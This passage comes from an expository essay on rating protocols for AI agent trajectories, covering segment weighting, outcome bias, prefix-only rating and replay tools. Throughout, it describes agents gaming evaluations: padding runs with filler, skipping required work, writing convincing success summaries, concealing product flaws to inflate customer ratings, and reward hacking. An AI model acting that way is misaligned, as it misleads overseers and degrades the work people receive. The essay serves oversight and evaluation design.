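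In general, adding t minutes of filler with score f to a trajectory that lasts T minutes and has weighted mean m changes the mean to (Tm + tf)/(T + t). This is higher than m whenever f is higher than m, so the worse the real work is, the easier it is to find filler that raises the mean. The table shows this and two other ways to raise it, assuming the other scores stay the same.

| What the agent does | Plain mean | Duration-weighted mean | Points per minute | Peak-end score |
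|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hour | 5.67 | 4.0 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Adds 60 minutes of filler scored 7 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.20 | 9 |
| Rushes the copying in 10 minutes, still scored 3 | 5.67 | 5.0 | 0.57 | 9 |
| Skips the copying altogether | 7.0 | 6.0 | 0.70 | 9 |

Scoring by points per minute penalises filler, but it also gives higher scores to agents that rush. Skipping the copying, which was the whole purpose of the job, improves every measure except the peak-end score, because an average over what the agent did doesn't include what it left out.

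The incentive to add filler can be even stronger when developers train with a reward model. Suppose they fit the model to segment scores, so that each step gets a value between 1 and 10, and training then maximises the sum over all steps. Every additional step increases the total reward, even if it scores only a 2. Developers therefore need to carry any length adjustment in the labels over into what training maximises, or apply a penalty for each step.

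### Weights that come from the task

The averages in the table go wrong because their weights depend on what the agent did. A designer can instead divide the task into parts and give each part a fixed weight before anyone has seen a trajectory. If copying has a weight of 60%, checking 30% and the summary 10%, the original hour scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.2. Skipping the copying lowers the score to 2.4, and filler adds nothing because it belongs to none of the parts.

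Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe an LLM judge that works this way to score agents that operate a web browser. A language model writes a rubric from the task description alone, listing criteria and the maximum points for each. The process score is the points the agent earned divided by the points available, counting only criteria that apply. For example, if the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are no organic ones, only the criterion for one kind will apply. Rosset and colleagues use separate calls to write the rubric and to score the agent against it, because a model that does both at once tends to write criteria that fit whatever the agent did.

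Rosset and colleagues' early rubrics had two faults that a designer could easily repeat with human raters. Some rubrics penalized agents for not meeting requirements that the task never stated. Others had criteria that depended on one another, so agents lost points several times for one early mistake. Segment labels have this second problem too. If the agent opens the wrong customer list in the second minute, raters need to know whether to mark down the next eleven clips as well. Rosset and colleagues score each criterion so that an earlier error doesn't count again. This keeps the process score informative about later work, but a separate outcome label then has to record how much damage the mistake did in the end.

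### Short steps that do lasting harm

Suppose the agent deletes the old database before confirming that the new one works. The command takes two seconds. If a rater gives those two seconds a 0 instead of the 8 that harmless work would have earned, the duration-weighted mean for the hour falls by 8 × 2/3600, or 0.004 points. If the rater gives the whole five-minute clip a 0, the mean falls by 0.67 points, and adding an hour of filler to the session would halve that drop.

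How long a segment lasts has little to do with how much depends on it. Counting steps instead of minutes doesn't help much, since the deletion is only one step. Averaging can do worse here than an ordinary overall rating, because a rater who remembers the deletion as the worst moment of the hour will probably mark the whole trajectory down, as it deserves.

A protocol that uses averages therefore needs a separate check for irreversible harm, with a penalty that good work elsewhere can't offset. For example, the designer might cap the total score at 2. Scores should still vary below the cap, because otherwise an agent that has already done harm has no reason to limit the damage.

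Rosset and colleagues run a separate pass over the trajectory to look for unrequested side effects, such as a warranty added to a purchase, because a rubric written beforehand can't list every way a task might go wrong. In their scheme, a side effect nearly always changes the outcome label to a failure, but it lowers the process score only partly, depending on how serious it is.

### What breaks do to people's judgments

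The psychological case for segments comes mainly from *On the Making of an Experience* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2000). It starts from a simple rule, that a verdict is the average of an episode's mean and its last moment. An episode that runs 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 then gets 7.75, and the same moments in reverse get 5.25, a gap of 2.5. If people judge each episode in three consecutive pairs by the same rule and average the three verdicts, the scores are 6.75 and 6.25, and the gap shrinks to 0.5. If they judge every moment separately, both episodes average 6.5.

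The remaining 0.5 affects how long segments should be. Raters who overweight endings will also overweight the end of each segment, and the bias disappears only if quality hardly changes within a segment. The half-point effect of position that Aldridge measured in television pictures occurred in clips of only 30 seconds. Shorter segments reduce the problem but require more ratings, since an hour contains 12 five-minute clips or 120 half-minute ones.

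To test the prediction, Ariely and Zauberman played unpleasant tones to 54 students. The loudness rose, fell, rose and then fell, or fell and then rose, but total loudness was the same in every pattern. Each student heard every pattern once without a break and once in five parts separated by five seconds of silence, and rated its overall annoyance from 0 to 100. Without breaks, students gave patterns that got louder at the end an average rating of 81.5 and patterns that got quieter 51.3. With breaks, the averages were 74.3 and 58.8, so the gap shrank from about 30 points to about 15.

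Some of the students also moved an on-screen marker throughout to show how annoyed they were. Their gap was 18.5 points, compared with 27.6 for students who gave only overall ratings. Ariely and Zauberman suggest that people who report from moment to moment divide the episode into parts for themselves.

Their other experiment is closer to judging performance. They showed 120 students bar charts of stock portfolios, supposedly chosen to match each student's investment strategy, and asked them how satisfied they were with their performance as investors. The bars changed either smoothly or in five steps. Again, steps and continuous rating both reduced the effect of the order. This time all the trials lasted equally long, so the extra time that the silences had added to the tones can't explain the result.

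The 1998 pain study shows a drawback of rating throughout. Ariely squeezed a finger of each of 40 volunteers in a vise for 10, 20 or 40 seconds. Each volunteer rated one set of trials both continuously and afterwards, and another set only afterwards. On the common scale described above, rising pressure scored 10.6 points higher than falling pressure when people gave only a final rating, but 3.8 points higher when they had also rated continuously. However, continuous rating also reduced the already small effect of the trial's length on the final rating. The final ratings had moved towards the average of each person's moment-by-moment ratings, and an average takes no account of length. A designer therefore can't rely on this method to make raters mark an agent down for wasting an hour.

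Ariely leaves open whether continuous rating changes how people remember the pain or only the number they report. The distinction matters more to a psychologist than to someone collecting labels, who needs only the number.

### Rating while the trajectory plays

Continuous rating is also the extreme case of segmentation, with segments a fraction of a second long. According to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, the usual method for video is to have viewers keep moving a slider to match their current opinion while software records its position every half second. Hands and Avons found that this eliminated the recency effect in viewers' ratings of 30-second television sequences. They don't report that it eliminated duration neglect, and the worst impairment in a sequence was the best predictor of its rating.

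Slider ratings lag behind events, and the length of the lag varies. In *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality* (2001), listeners took about 10 seconds to respond to a large drop in quality and about 30 seconds to respond to a large improvement, so moving all the ratings back by a fixed amount can't correct for both. In Ariely's study, people also needed time to move the marker from its starting position, so he discarded the first four seconds. The method therefore suits slow changes in a robot's movement better than a deletion that takes two seconds. It is also awkward for written logs, which raters read at their own pace.

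The evidence from all of these studies concerns people's ratings rather than any policy. Most of it concerns a single overall verdict that people gave after the breaks or the continuous rating, whereas a protocol that combines segment labels by formula doesn't use such a verdict. The experiments support the view that attention to parts makes people's judgments more even, but they don't show whether raters label an agent's segments correctly.

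### Step labels in AI training

AI developers began labelling parts of a trajectory for a different reason. Faulty reasoning can still lead to the right answer. They call labelling the steps process supervision and labelling the result outcome supervision. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two on school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their language models got about as many final answers right with either kind of supervision, but getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback.

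Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with *Let's verify step by step*, which used harder problems and about 800,000 human labels of single steps. They had reward models pick the best of many candidate solutions to each problem. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. They did not train a policy against either model, so the result shows a better learned reward (level 3 in the scheme above) but not how a policy would exploit it.

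Human step labels are expensive, so researchers later looked for substitutes. *Math-Shepherd*, by Wang and colleagues (2024), has a language model finish a solution several times from a given step and scores the step by how often the final answer is correct. The score therefore depends on the ending, and a bad step gets a good score if the model usually recovers from it. In *The lessons of developing process reward models in mathematical reasoning* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that such labels generally produced worse reward models than labels from people or LLM judges. They also found that some process reward models gave their lowest scores mostly to the step that states the final answer, a sign that these models had partly reverted to scoring outcomes.

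DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1. It found that steps were hard to define and check, and that a learned process reward led to reward hacking. None of this work tested whether step labels reduce peak-end bias. Moreover, a step in mathematics is usually either valid or not, while someone rating an agent has to decide how much care is enough.

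### How far raters agree about process

Rosset and colleagues measured how far people agree on such decisions. At least two outside annotators labelled each of 106 trajectories of a web-browsing agent. After ten practice trajectories with known labels, the annotators used a rubric without scores to judge whether the agent had achieved the user's goal (outcome) and how well it had worked towards it (process). Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.53 and 0.57 for outcome and between 0.36 and 0.45 for process.

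Some of the difference may come from how the study turned scores into labels. In the final data, a process score of at least 0.8 out of 1 counts as a success. A rule like this treats scores of 0.79 and 0.81 as complete disagreement. The annotators also judged process over whole trajectories, not segments, so the figures are only a rough guide to segment labels. They still suggest that designers who move from outcome to process labels should expect more disagreement and budget for more raters.

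Averaging many labels reduces error if raters' errors are independent. If each label has a typical error of σ, the mean of twelve equal clips has an error of σ/√12, or 0.29σ. The three unequal segments of the database job have duration weights of 2/3, 1/4 and 1/12, so their weighted average has an error of σ × √(0.444 + 0.063 + 0.007) = 0.72σ, because it depends mostly on one label. This favours equal clips even where a weighted average would give the same expected score.

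Errors that raters share don't shrink this way. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the LLM judge's verdict and reasons, 16.6% of the outcome judgments changed. Nearly all went from success to failure, after the judge had pointed out a failure the annotator had missed.

### Judging a segment without its future

One argument against using segments at all is that comparing complete trajectories may reduce problems from wrong assumptions about how people form preferences. For this reason, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask for preferences between complete trajectories in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, and use them to correct a hand-written reward function.

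In the driving game from the previous section, a sensible rater prefers the car that heads for the goal. If the reward model is trained as if the rater compared only the rewards inside the two segments, it will undervalue the other car's coin. Complete trajectories avoid this problem if they start from the same situation and involve no chance, because total reward, regret and change in expected return then all rank them in the same order.

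The experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't show how much this helps with human raters, because a program generated the preferences from the same formula that the reward model assumes. When people rate whole trajectories, they again overweight the endings, which segments were meant to prevent. That may be a minor problem for a game of ten moves, but when each trajectory is an agent's six-hour log, a rater probably can't compare two of them carefully, so segments are more practical.

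A designer who uses segments can reduce the confusion by asking raters for scores rather than choices between pairs, and by separating the quality of the work from the progress it made. Raters would score whether the agent's actions were justified by what it knew at the time, and separately whether the segment brought the task closer to completion. The hour of neat reformatting would score well on quality and badly on progress, so the designer could give it no weight.

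## Hiding the outcome and later steps from raters

To judge whether an agent's actions were justified by what it knew at the time, raters have to ignore what happened next, which people find hard. An agent that deletes an old database without a backup is equally reckless whether or not the new copy works, but a rater who has just seen the new copy working is likely to be more forgiving. A designer can hide the result until the rater has judged the decision, but the result is sometimes the best evidence the rater has.

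### Evidence of outcome bias

It is sometimes reasonable to take results into account. If a patient dies in surgery, a reviewer can reasonably suspect that the surgeon had seen signs of danger that aren't in the file. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, therefore looked for outcome bias only where the judge has all the relevant information that the decision maker had. The judge then learns nothing more about the decision from the result, so the result shouldn't change the rating. They also stated the probabilities of the possible results, to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely a result had seemed once it is known.

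In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they had remembered and repeated their first answer, so the experiment probably understates the effect.

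Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the design changed. Even participants who said that results shouldn't count gave ratings 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success (confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Instructing raters to ignore the result is therefore unlikely to be enough.

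Outcomes influence experts' judgments too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. For each case they wrote a second version that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent, or the reverse. Severity affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 cases. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury became permanent and rose by 28 when it became temporary. The reviewers read short case abstracts that left out much of what the anaesthetist could see, so by Baron and Hershey's standard some may have drawn a reasonable inference from the outcome.

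Knowing the outcome doesn't always sway doctors' judgments. When researchers asked primary care doctors whether the patients in several malpractice cases should have seen a specialist, changing the patient's outcome made little difference to their answers. The outcome may have seemed less relevant because the question was about the right action rather than the quality of someone's care.

### Three ways to hide a result

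Suppose a coding agent takes 30 steps to fix a bug. It edits a file at step 12, runs the project's tests at step 27 and writes a summary for the user at step 30.

The easiest protocol hides only the success label, the grade that a program or an earlier reviewer gave the run. This achieves little here because raters still see all 30 steps. Step 27 shows whether the tests passed, and the agent probably says in its summary that the bug is gone. The summary is the more dangerous leak because the agent writes it and can benefit from outcome bias by claiming success convincingly, even when it has failed.

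A stricter protocol hides the final state. The software removes the test results, the summary and the finished program, so raters see only steps 1 to 26. Raters can sometimes infer the result from those steps. If the agent returns to the same file at steps 15, 18 and 21, they can guess that the edit at step 12 didn't work. Like segment boundaries, the cutoff must also be set by a rule that the policy can't influence. If raters never saw anything after the first test run, the policy could learn to run a test early and work carelessly afterwards.

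Prefix-only rating removes most of these leaks. The rater sees the task and the first step, scores that step, and only then sees the next one. The software doesn't let raters change earlier scores. It should also hide the total number of steps, since raters can infer from a nearly full progress bar that the agent is about to finish. Nobody should rate two attempts at the same task if the first reveals which approach works.

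A step usually consists of an action and the environment's response to it, and the response is itself a small outcome. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, give a formula that separates the two. Let v_t be the expected final result given everything up to and including step t, and let q_t be the expected final result once the agent has chosen its action at step t but before the response arrives. Then

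v_t − v_{t−1} = (q_t − v_{t−1}) + (v_t − q_t)

The first bracket is the contribution of the action, and the second is the contribution of the response. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success and chooses a search that raises it to 70% on average. This time the search finds nothing, and the chance drops to 40%. The choice added 10 percentage points, and the response took away 30. A rater who sees the empty search before scoring the step will be tempted to mark down a good decision, so the interface should show the action, record the score and then show the response.

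A label for a single step can still reflect what comes after it. In process supervision, someone may label step 3 after reading the whole solution, and automatic labels like those in *Math-Shepherd* depend on whether continuations from that step reach the correct answer.

Prefix-only rating is slow, because raters can't skim ahead to find the important parts. It also doesn't prevent a rater who liked the first five steps from being generous to the sixth. Having a different rater score each step would prevent that, but each rater would have to read every step up to the one they score. For a 30-step trajectory, that adds up to 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 steps of reading. Scoring only at steps 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 reduces the total to 90.

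### Notes from earlier reviewers

Raters can also learn the result from material shown alongside the trajectory. Many pipelines run a first check and pass its verdict to the next judge. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of passing on a false verdict.

Brown and colleagues gave four LLM judges the whole trajectory and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge first assessed every item three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the trajectory and was confident of the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's previously correct verdicts, and every judge lost some correct verdicts on each of the five datasets. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the trajectory flipped about one in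 ten correct verdicts.

A panel of three language models compared each judge's work with and without the note. For the two judges from Anthropic's Claude family, the panel attributed 67% to 75% of the harmful changes to deference, meaning that the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. These two judges changed their verdicts more often on items they investigated for longer, while the two open-weight judges changed theirs less often on such items. Telling a judge to investigate more is therefore not a dependable remedy.

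Warning the judge worked better, but it also prevented some helpful corrections. Brown and colleagues tested several remedies on one of the Claude judges. A single line saying that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut the share of correct verdicts that the judge changed to wrong ones from 18% to 5%. But the fake notes in this experiment always contradicted the judge, so they were correct whenever its verdict was wrong. The warning cut the resulting corrections from 30% to 12%. Only about a third of the corrections reflected better investigation, so some of those the warning prevented would have come from the judge deferring to a note that happened to be right.

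Showing judges the note only after they have given a verdict keeps them from deferring to it, and the information is still available. Nobody has shown that human reviewers would defer as often as these judges did. In Rosset and colleagues' study, annotators also changed some of their verdicts after seeing those of an LLM judge, but they saw its reasons as well.

### Scoring the work before revealing the result

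A protocol can get both judgments from the same rater by asking for them in sequence. The rater scores the process, and the software locks that score before showing the result, which the rater scores separately. Raters therefore don't have to try to ignore a result they already know. The designer can then combine the two scores with fixed weights, as with segment labels.

The software can measure the bias by asking for the process score again after revealing the result, while keeping the locked score as the label. Suppose the second score is on average 0.2 points higher than the first when the run succeeded and 1.1 points lower when it failed. Knowing the result has then added 1.3 points to the difference between successful and failed runs. This probably understates the bias, because raters remember their first score, as Baron and Hershey's students did. To avoid this problem, the designer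 can show a random tenth of the raters the result before they score the process, then compare their scores with everyone else's locked scores.

Some revisions made after seeing the result are justified. For example, a rater who learns that a test failed may recheck step 12 and notice that the agent typed the wrong file name, which the rater had missed. The protocol can accept such a revision if the rater cites something that was visible before the result, not just the failure itself, and a second rater who doesn't know the result agrees that it was a mistake.

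### An experiment on what a judge sees

He et al. tested how later information affects LLM judges. They took 70 runs from ten software projects, in which a coding agent searched for the files that needed changing to fix a reported bug, and had a judge pick the step to blame in each run. In one condition the judge saw the whole run and its result, and in the other it saw only the first 60%, without the result. The model and scoring instructions stayed the same.

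With everything visible, the judge blamed a later step in 59 of the 70 runs, the same step in ten and an earlier step in one. On average, the blamed step moved later by 0.537 of the run's length (confidence interval 0.459 to 0.610), from 21% to 75% of the way through. He and colleagues repeated the comparison on 23 of the runs with three judges, including one specialised in code, and found average shifts of between 0.39 and 0.53.

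When the judge could see everything, nine in ten of the steps it chose either opened or revealed one of the files the agent was meant to find, compared with 41% of all steps. Among these relevant steps, it favoured the later ones. He et al. conclude that such a judge picks steps that look relevant in light of what followed, which isn't the same as finding the step that changed the result.

The paper describes the visibility of later steps as the only difference between the two conditions, but its appendix shows two more. One judge knew the result and the other didn't, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the later steps from the effect of the outcome. The judge with the shortened run also couldn't blame anything in the last 40%, which it never saw. Even without any bias, this would move the average position of the blamed step 0.2 earlier, since a judge that chose steps at random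 would average 0.5 of the way through the full run and 0.3 with the shortened one.

Comparing relative positions gives a rough idea of how much the cut-off matters. The judge's average choice was 75% of the way through the full run, but only 36% of the way through the shortened run (0.214/0.6). If it had chosen the same relative position both times, its average choice in the shortened run would have been at 0.45 of the full length, a shift of 0.30. That leaves about 0.24 of the observed 0.537 shift unaccounted for. The cut-off alone probably doesn't explain the result, though the true effect may be much smaller than 0.537. He and colleagues had caught a worse version of this problem in an earlier design, which cut each run just before the step their own estimate had singled out.

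A better version would make every judge choose from the first 60% of the steps. One group of judges would also see the rest of the run, another the result, a third both, and a fourth neither.

Even a clean shift wouldn't prove that the later choice was wrong. He and colleagues tried to build a reference by restarting runs from intermediate points and checking how often they succeeded. Of 190 estimated step effects, 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce, and none survived correction for the number of tests. They therefore can't say which step mattered in any particular run. Only 19 of the 70 runs had failed, so in most of them it isn't clear what the judge was blaming the step for. In a successful search, a late step that found the right file could well be decisive.

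The experiment is evidence that extra information changes an LLM judge's verdicts (level 1 in the earlier scheme), but not that hiding this information makes them more accurate. It involved no human raters, and nobody trained a policy on the verdicts.

No comparable experiment with people rating an AI agent appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence is from *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), which analysed data from people who searched dangerous buildings in a simulation while a robot advised them when to put on protective gear. The robot's recommendations followed a fixed script, so people who had the same version of the robot got different results only because they differed in when they followed or ignored its advice.

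Participants who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent. Each extra correct decision was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale in one data set (199 people) and 0.10 points higher in the other (159 people). The evidence for ratings of the robot's ability was weaker. These are correlations. The raters had also experienced the results first-hand, so the effect may be smaller in someone who only reads a log. But developers collect ratings under much the same conditions when they ask users to rate an agent straight after working with it.

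### Two results from training that seem to conflict

Hiding later steps from raters doesn't by itself stop those steps from influencing the policy. Reinforcement learning normally gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, so a poor early step can still be reinforced if it leads to high scores later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) removes that credit. An overseer scores each step by how promising it looks, and training reinforces the step based on that score, without adding later rewards.

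In one of their tasks, for example, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes those tests. The numbers below are invented.

| | Overseer's score for the tests | Reward for passing them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Thorough tests | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Training on the total favours weak tests because they are easy to pass. When MONA adjusts how the model writes tests, it compares only the scores for that step, 3 and 8, so it favours thorough ones. In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning produced this sort of multi-step cheating, and MONA prevented it without anyone having to detect it. However, the model can't learn good strategies if the overseer fails to appreciate their early steps. MONA also doesn't protect against a step that looks better than it is.

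Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *RLHS*, which studies AI systems that advise people, for example on which product to buy. A customer who rates the assistant right after the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Ordinary RLHF taught assistants to make customers optimistic, for instance by concealing that a product lacked a feature they needed, so ratings rose while customers got less of what they wanted.

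Liang and colleagues then showed evaluators a simulated account of what happened after the advice before asking them to rate it. Assistants trained on these later ratings served customers better than those trained on immediate ones. Language models played the customers during training, but the assistants trained on later ratings also did better in evaluations by people. This is the closest evidence in this section to a closed-loop test (level 4) of hiding outcomes, and it counts against hiding them.

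The two findings are compatible because the judges differed in what they could recognise before seeing the outcome. MONA's overseer could recognise a weak test by reading it, and the later reward was untrustworthy because the policy had written the tests that determined it. The customer couldn't recognise bad advice when it was given, and the simulated purchase showed what the assistant had left out. Under a prefix-only protocol, raters who can't recognise bad advice either would reward confident plans and plausible explanations whether or not they work.

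Neither study tested whether hiding results makes human raters fairer. The overseers in MONA's experiments were automated, and Farquhar and colleagues changed how training uses scores rather than what a biased rater sees.

### When raters need the result

Baron and Hershey's condition, that the judge knows everything relevant that the decision maker knew, helps decide which case applies. An agent's log contains the files and messages the agent saw, so a rater can often have the same information. But a rater who can't read code well may be unable to interpret that information, and then has little to judge by except whether the program works.

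Suppose such a rater thinks the edit at step 12 is equally likely to be good or bad. A good edit leads to a working program 90% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. If the program works, the chance that the edit was good rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.20) = 69%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30) = 14%. Hiding the result leaves this rater guessing at 50%. An expert who has read the edit and knows it is good has no reason to change that verdict whatever the result, so hiding the result from the expert removes bias without removing useful information.

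The result is weaker evidence about a step when more happens between that step and the end. Suppose that, after many further steps, a good edit leads to success 62% of the time and a bad one 58%. A success now raises the non-expert's estimate that the edit was good only from 50% to 52%. The outcome may still sway the rater as strongly as before, but nearly all of that influence is now error. He and colleagues could not detect the effects of single steps even with repeated replays, which suggests that agents' runs can be like this, although eight replays per point may have been too few to find modest effects.

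Hiding the result therefore makes most sense when raters can judge the steps competently and the result is far off, depends on luck or comes from the agent's own report. It makes least sense when a step's defects don't show until someone relies on the work. The designer can then often give raters better evidence than the final outcome. For example, separate tests run on the program as it stood after step 12 show whether the edit worked, regardless of what the agent did later.

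## Replaying the full trajectory

Raters can't judge steps they never see, so an obvious way to keep them from overweighting the ending is to show them the whole record and let them go back over it. The replay can still stop before the result if the designer wants to hide it. But a complete record helps only if raters look at the parts they would otherwise pass over, and most replay tools do more to make those parts available than to draw attention to them.

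### Having the record and checking it

The clearest evidence that having access to the full trajectory differs from paying attention to it comes from LLM judges. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, the judge prompted to check each step caught every fault that left the final reply unchanged, such as issuing a refund without checking the customer's eligibility.

In a follow-up, Mohammadi gave the judge every step but told it to report a fault only if the final reply gave it a reason to. Its paired discrimination fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The judge still caught all 100 refunds that the agent made without the check or for the wrong amount. But it caught only 32 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up the policy for a product that didn't exist, and 6 of 50 in which the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the policy. The judge saw the same record in both conditions, so it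 missed these faults because of what it was told to look for.

The judge that checked the steps still missed most of the false statements in the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to the reply in each of 50 otherwise correct runs, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The step-checking judge from the original test caught one of these sentences all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once across 42 runs.

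Mohammadi also let a language model run the support desk for 60 episodes, in place of the script that had produced the clean runs. Automatic checks found 13 faulty episodes, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only six. The seven it passed all ended with a reply that read like a resolution, which suggests that a plausible ending can mislead even a judge that has the full record. The sample is small, and the same 14-billion-parameter model played both agent and judge. Mohammadi used no human raters and did not train a policy on the verdicts.

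### What a policy gains from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what happened. Their rater fills the gaps with beliefs. If o is what the rater sees, B(τ | o) is the probability the rater then gives to trajectory τ, and G(τ) is that trajectory's true value, the rating is

Σ B(τ | o) × G(τ), summed over all the trajectories the rater thinks possible

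Training maximises this number, so a policy can gain by changing what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes raters overestimate its work. In overjustification, the policy gives up some real value to stop raters from underestimating its work.

The support desk can illustrate both, with invented numbers. A refund is worth 10 if the agent checked eligibility and 2 if it didn't. A rater who sees only the reply thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent checked, and so values the refund at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Checking makes the customer wait, which lowers the value by 0.5. The rater sees the wait but doesn't take it as a sign that the agent checked. The agent can also write a report that proves it checked, which lowers the value by another 1.

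| What the agent does | True value | Rating from the reply alone | Rating from the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks without mentioning it | 9.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Skips the check | 2.0 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Checks and writes the report | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

When raters see only the reply, the best behaviour gets the lowest rating. Writing the report scores slightly higher than skipping the check, so the policy wastes effort on showing its work. If the report took 1.2 units of effort instead of 1, skipping the check would score highest.

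The last column assumes that the rater reads everything. Suppose instead that the rater has the full record but looks at the relevant step only with probability a, and otherwise judges by the reply. The agent that checks without mentioning it then averages 7.9 + 1.6a, and the agent that skips the check averages 8.4 − 6.4a. Checking without mentioning it beats skipping once a exceeds 1/16, or about 6%, but beats the report only once a exceeds 37.5%. In this example, a little attention removes the incentive to cheat, while much more is needed to remove the incentive to act in ways meant to impress raters. The thresholds depend on the invented numbers and assume that a rater who looks at the step understands it.

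Replay also can't show what the recording left out. Rewatching OpenAI's robot hand from the same angle wouldn't have shown raters whether it was grasping the object. With software agents, the record should come from the environment and include the commands that ran and what they returned. If the agent writes the record itself, a rater who reads all of it still sees only what the agent included.

### Looping, scrubbing and compulsory viewing

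The simplest form of replay is a video that loops until the rater answers. Bewley and Lécué used this in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, where 62 people each compared ten pairs of short videos for each of four simulated tasks. The two videos in a pair looped side by side with no time limit. Bewley and Lécué hoped that letting people review every part many times would "partially mitigate the peak-end effect".

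Bewley and Lécué didn't test whether looping the videos helped. Every participant saw looping videos, so there was no comparison group that watched only once. The policies trained on the participants' labels don't show whether it helped either. They came close to the results from computer-generated labels in two tasks and failed in the other two. In one failure, a maze with food at the end, the policy solved most of the maze but had no incentive to go on to the food. Bewley and Lécué suspect the cause was their credit assignment, which spread the value of each trajectory evenly over its steps and so didn't reflect that reaching the food was essential.

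Looping the clip may reduce the ending's influence on ratings, because the last thing raters see before answering could be any part of it, and a second viewing can reveal what they missed in the first. It is less clear why looping would help with standout moments, since raters see the most striking one again on every loop.

Free scrubbing, which lets the rater drag a slider to any point, suits long recordings because the rater can return to a doubtful step without replaying everything else. But it also lets a hurried rater skip to the end, which the protocol is meant to prevent. Raters can also miss steps in written logs, because many interfaces collapse long outputs to save space. By default, raters see only the agent's short, tidy messages and have to click to see the rest. A policy trained on those ratings could earn higher ones by producing outputs long enough to be collapsed.

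Designers can make viewing compulsory by locking the rating buttons until every part has been on screen, but a rater can still leave the video running and do something else. The software can also record which parts each rater opened and for how long. From these records, the designer can tell that a rater skipped step 12, but not whether a rater who had it on screen understood it. The designer can check for understanding by repeating the planted-flaw test under the new interface.

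### Marking the moments to review

Software can mark the important moments so that raters don't have to find them. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) tested such a system on people rating a robot. They first studied 12 people using an ordinary interface. Each compared 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picks up a can and puts it in a bin, then talked the researchers through a recording of their screen. One hadn't noticed the can bump the table. Many had trouble settling on criteria because they didn't know what range of behaviour to expect, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

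Lyu and colleagues then built a system with buttons for events such as a collision or the moment the robot lets go of the can. Pressing one loops that part of the video, or of both videos if the event occurs in both. Each trajectory has a chart showing the feature on which it differs most from the average. The software starts with varied pairs so that raters learn the range early. It occasionally repeats an earlier pair, praises raters who give the same answer again and suggests a break to those who don't.

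The main experiment had 42 new participants, half using FARPLS and half using an ordinary side-by-side display. Each labelled 105 different pairs and ten repeated ones.

| Measure | Ordinary display | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Average total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| "I may overlook some important details" (1–7) | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| The system helps me identify important features (1–7) | 4.10 | 5.76 |

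The differences in consistency, time and perceived help were statistically significant, but the difference in overlooked details was not. Lyu and colleagues take the neutral answers in both groups to mean that people don't know what they overlook, which fits what the participants said in interviews. Of the 21 people with the ordinary display, 18 had ignored power use, 14 contact force and 8 the angle of the gripper to the can, while none had ignored collisions. The FARPLS group reported noticing all 11 features, but the system had those features built in, and nobody can see power use or contact force in a video. This finding shows the value of adding information to a replay rather than of watching it more carefully.

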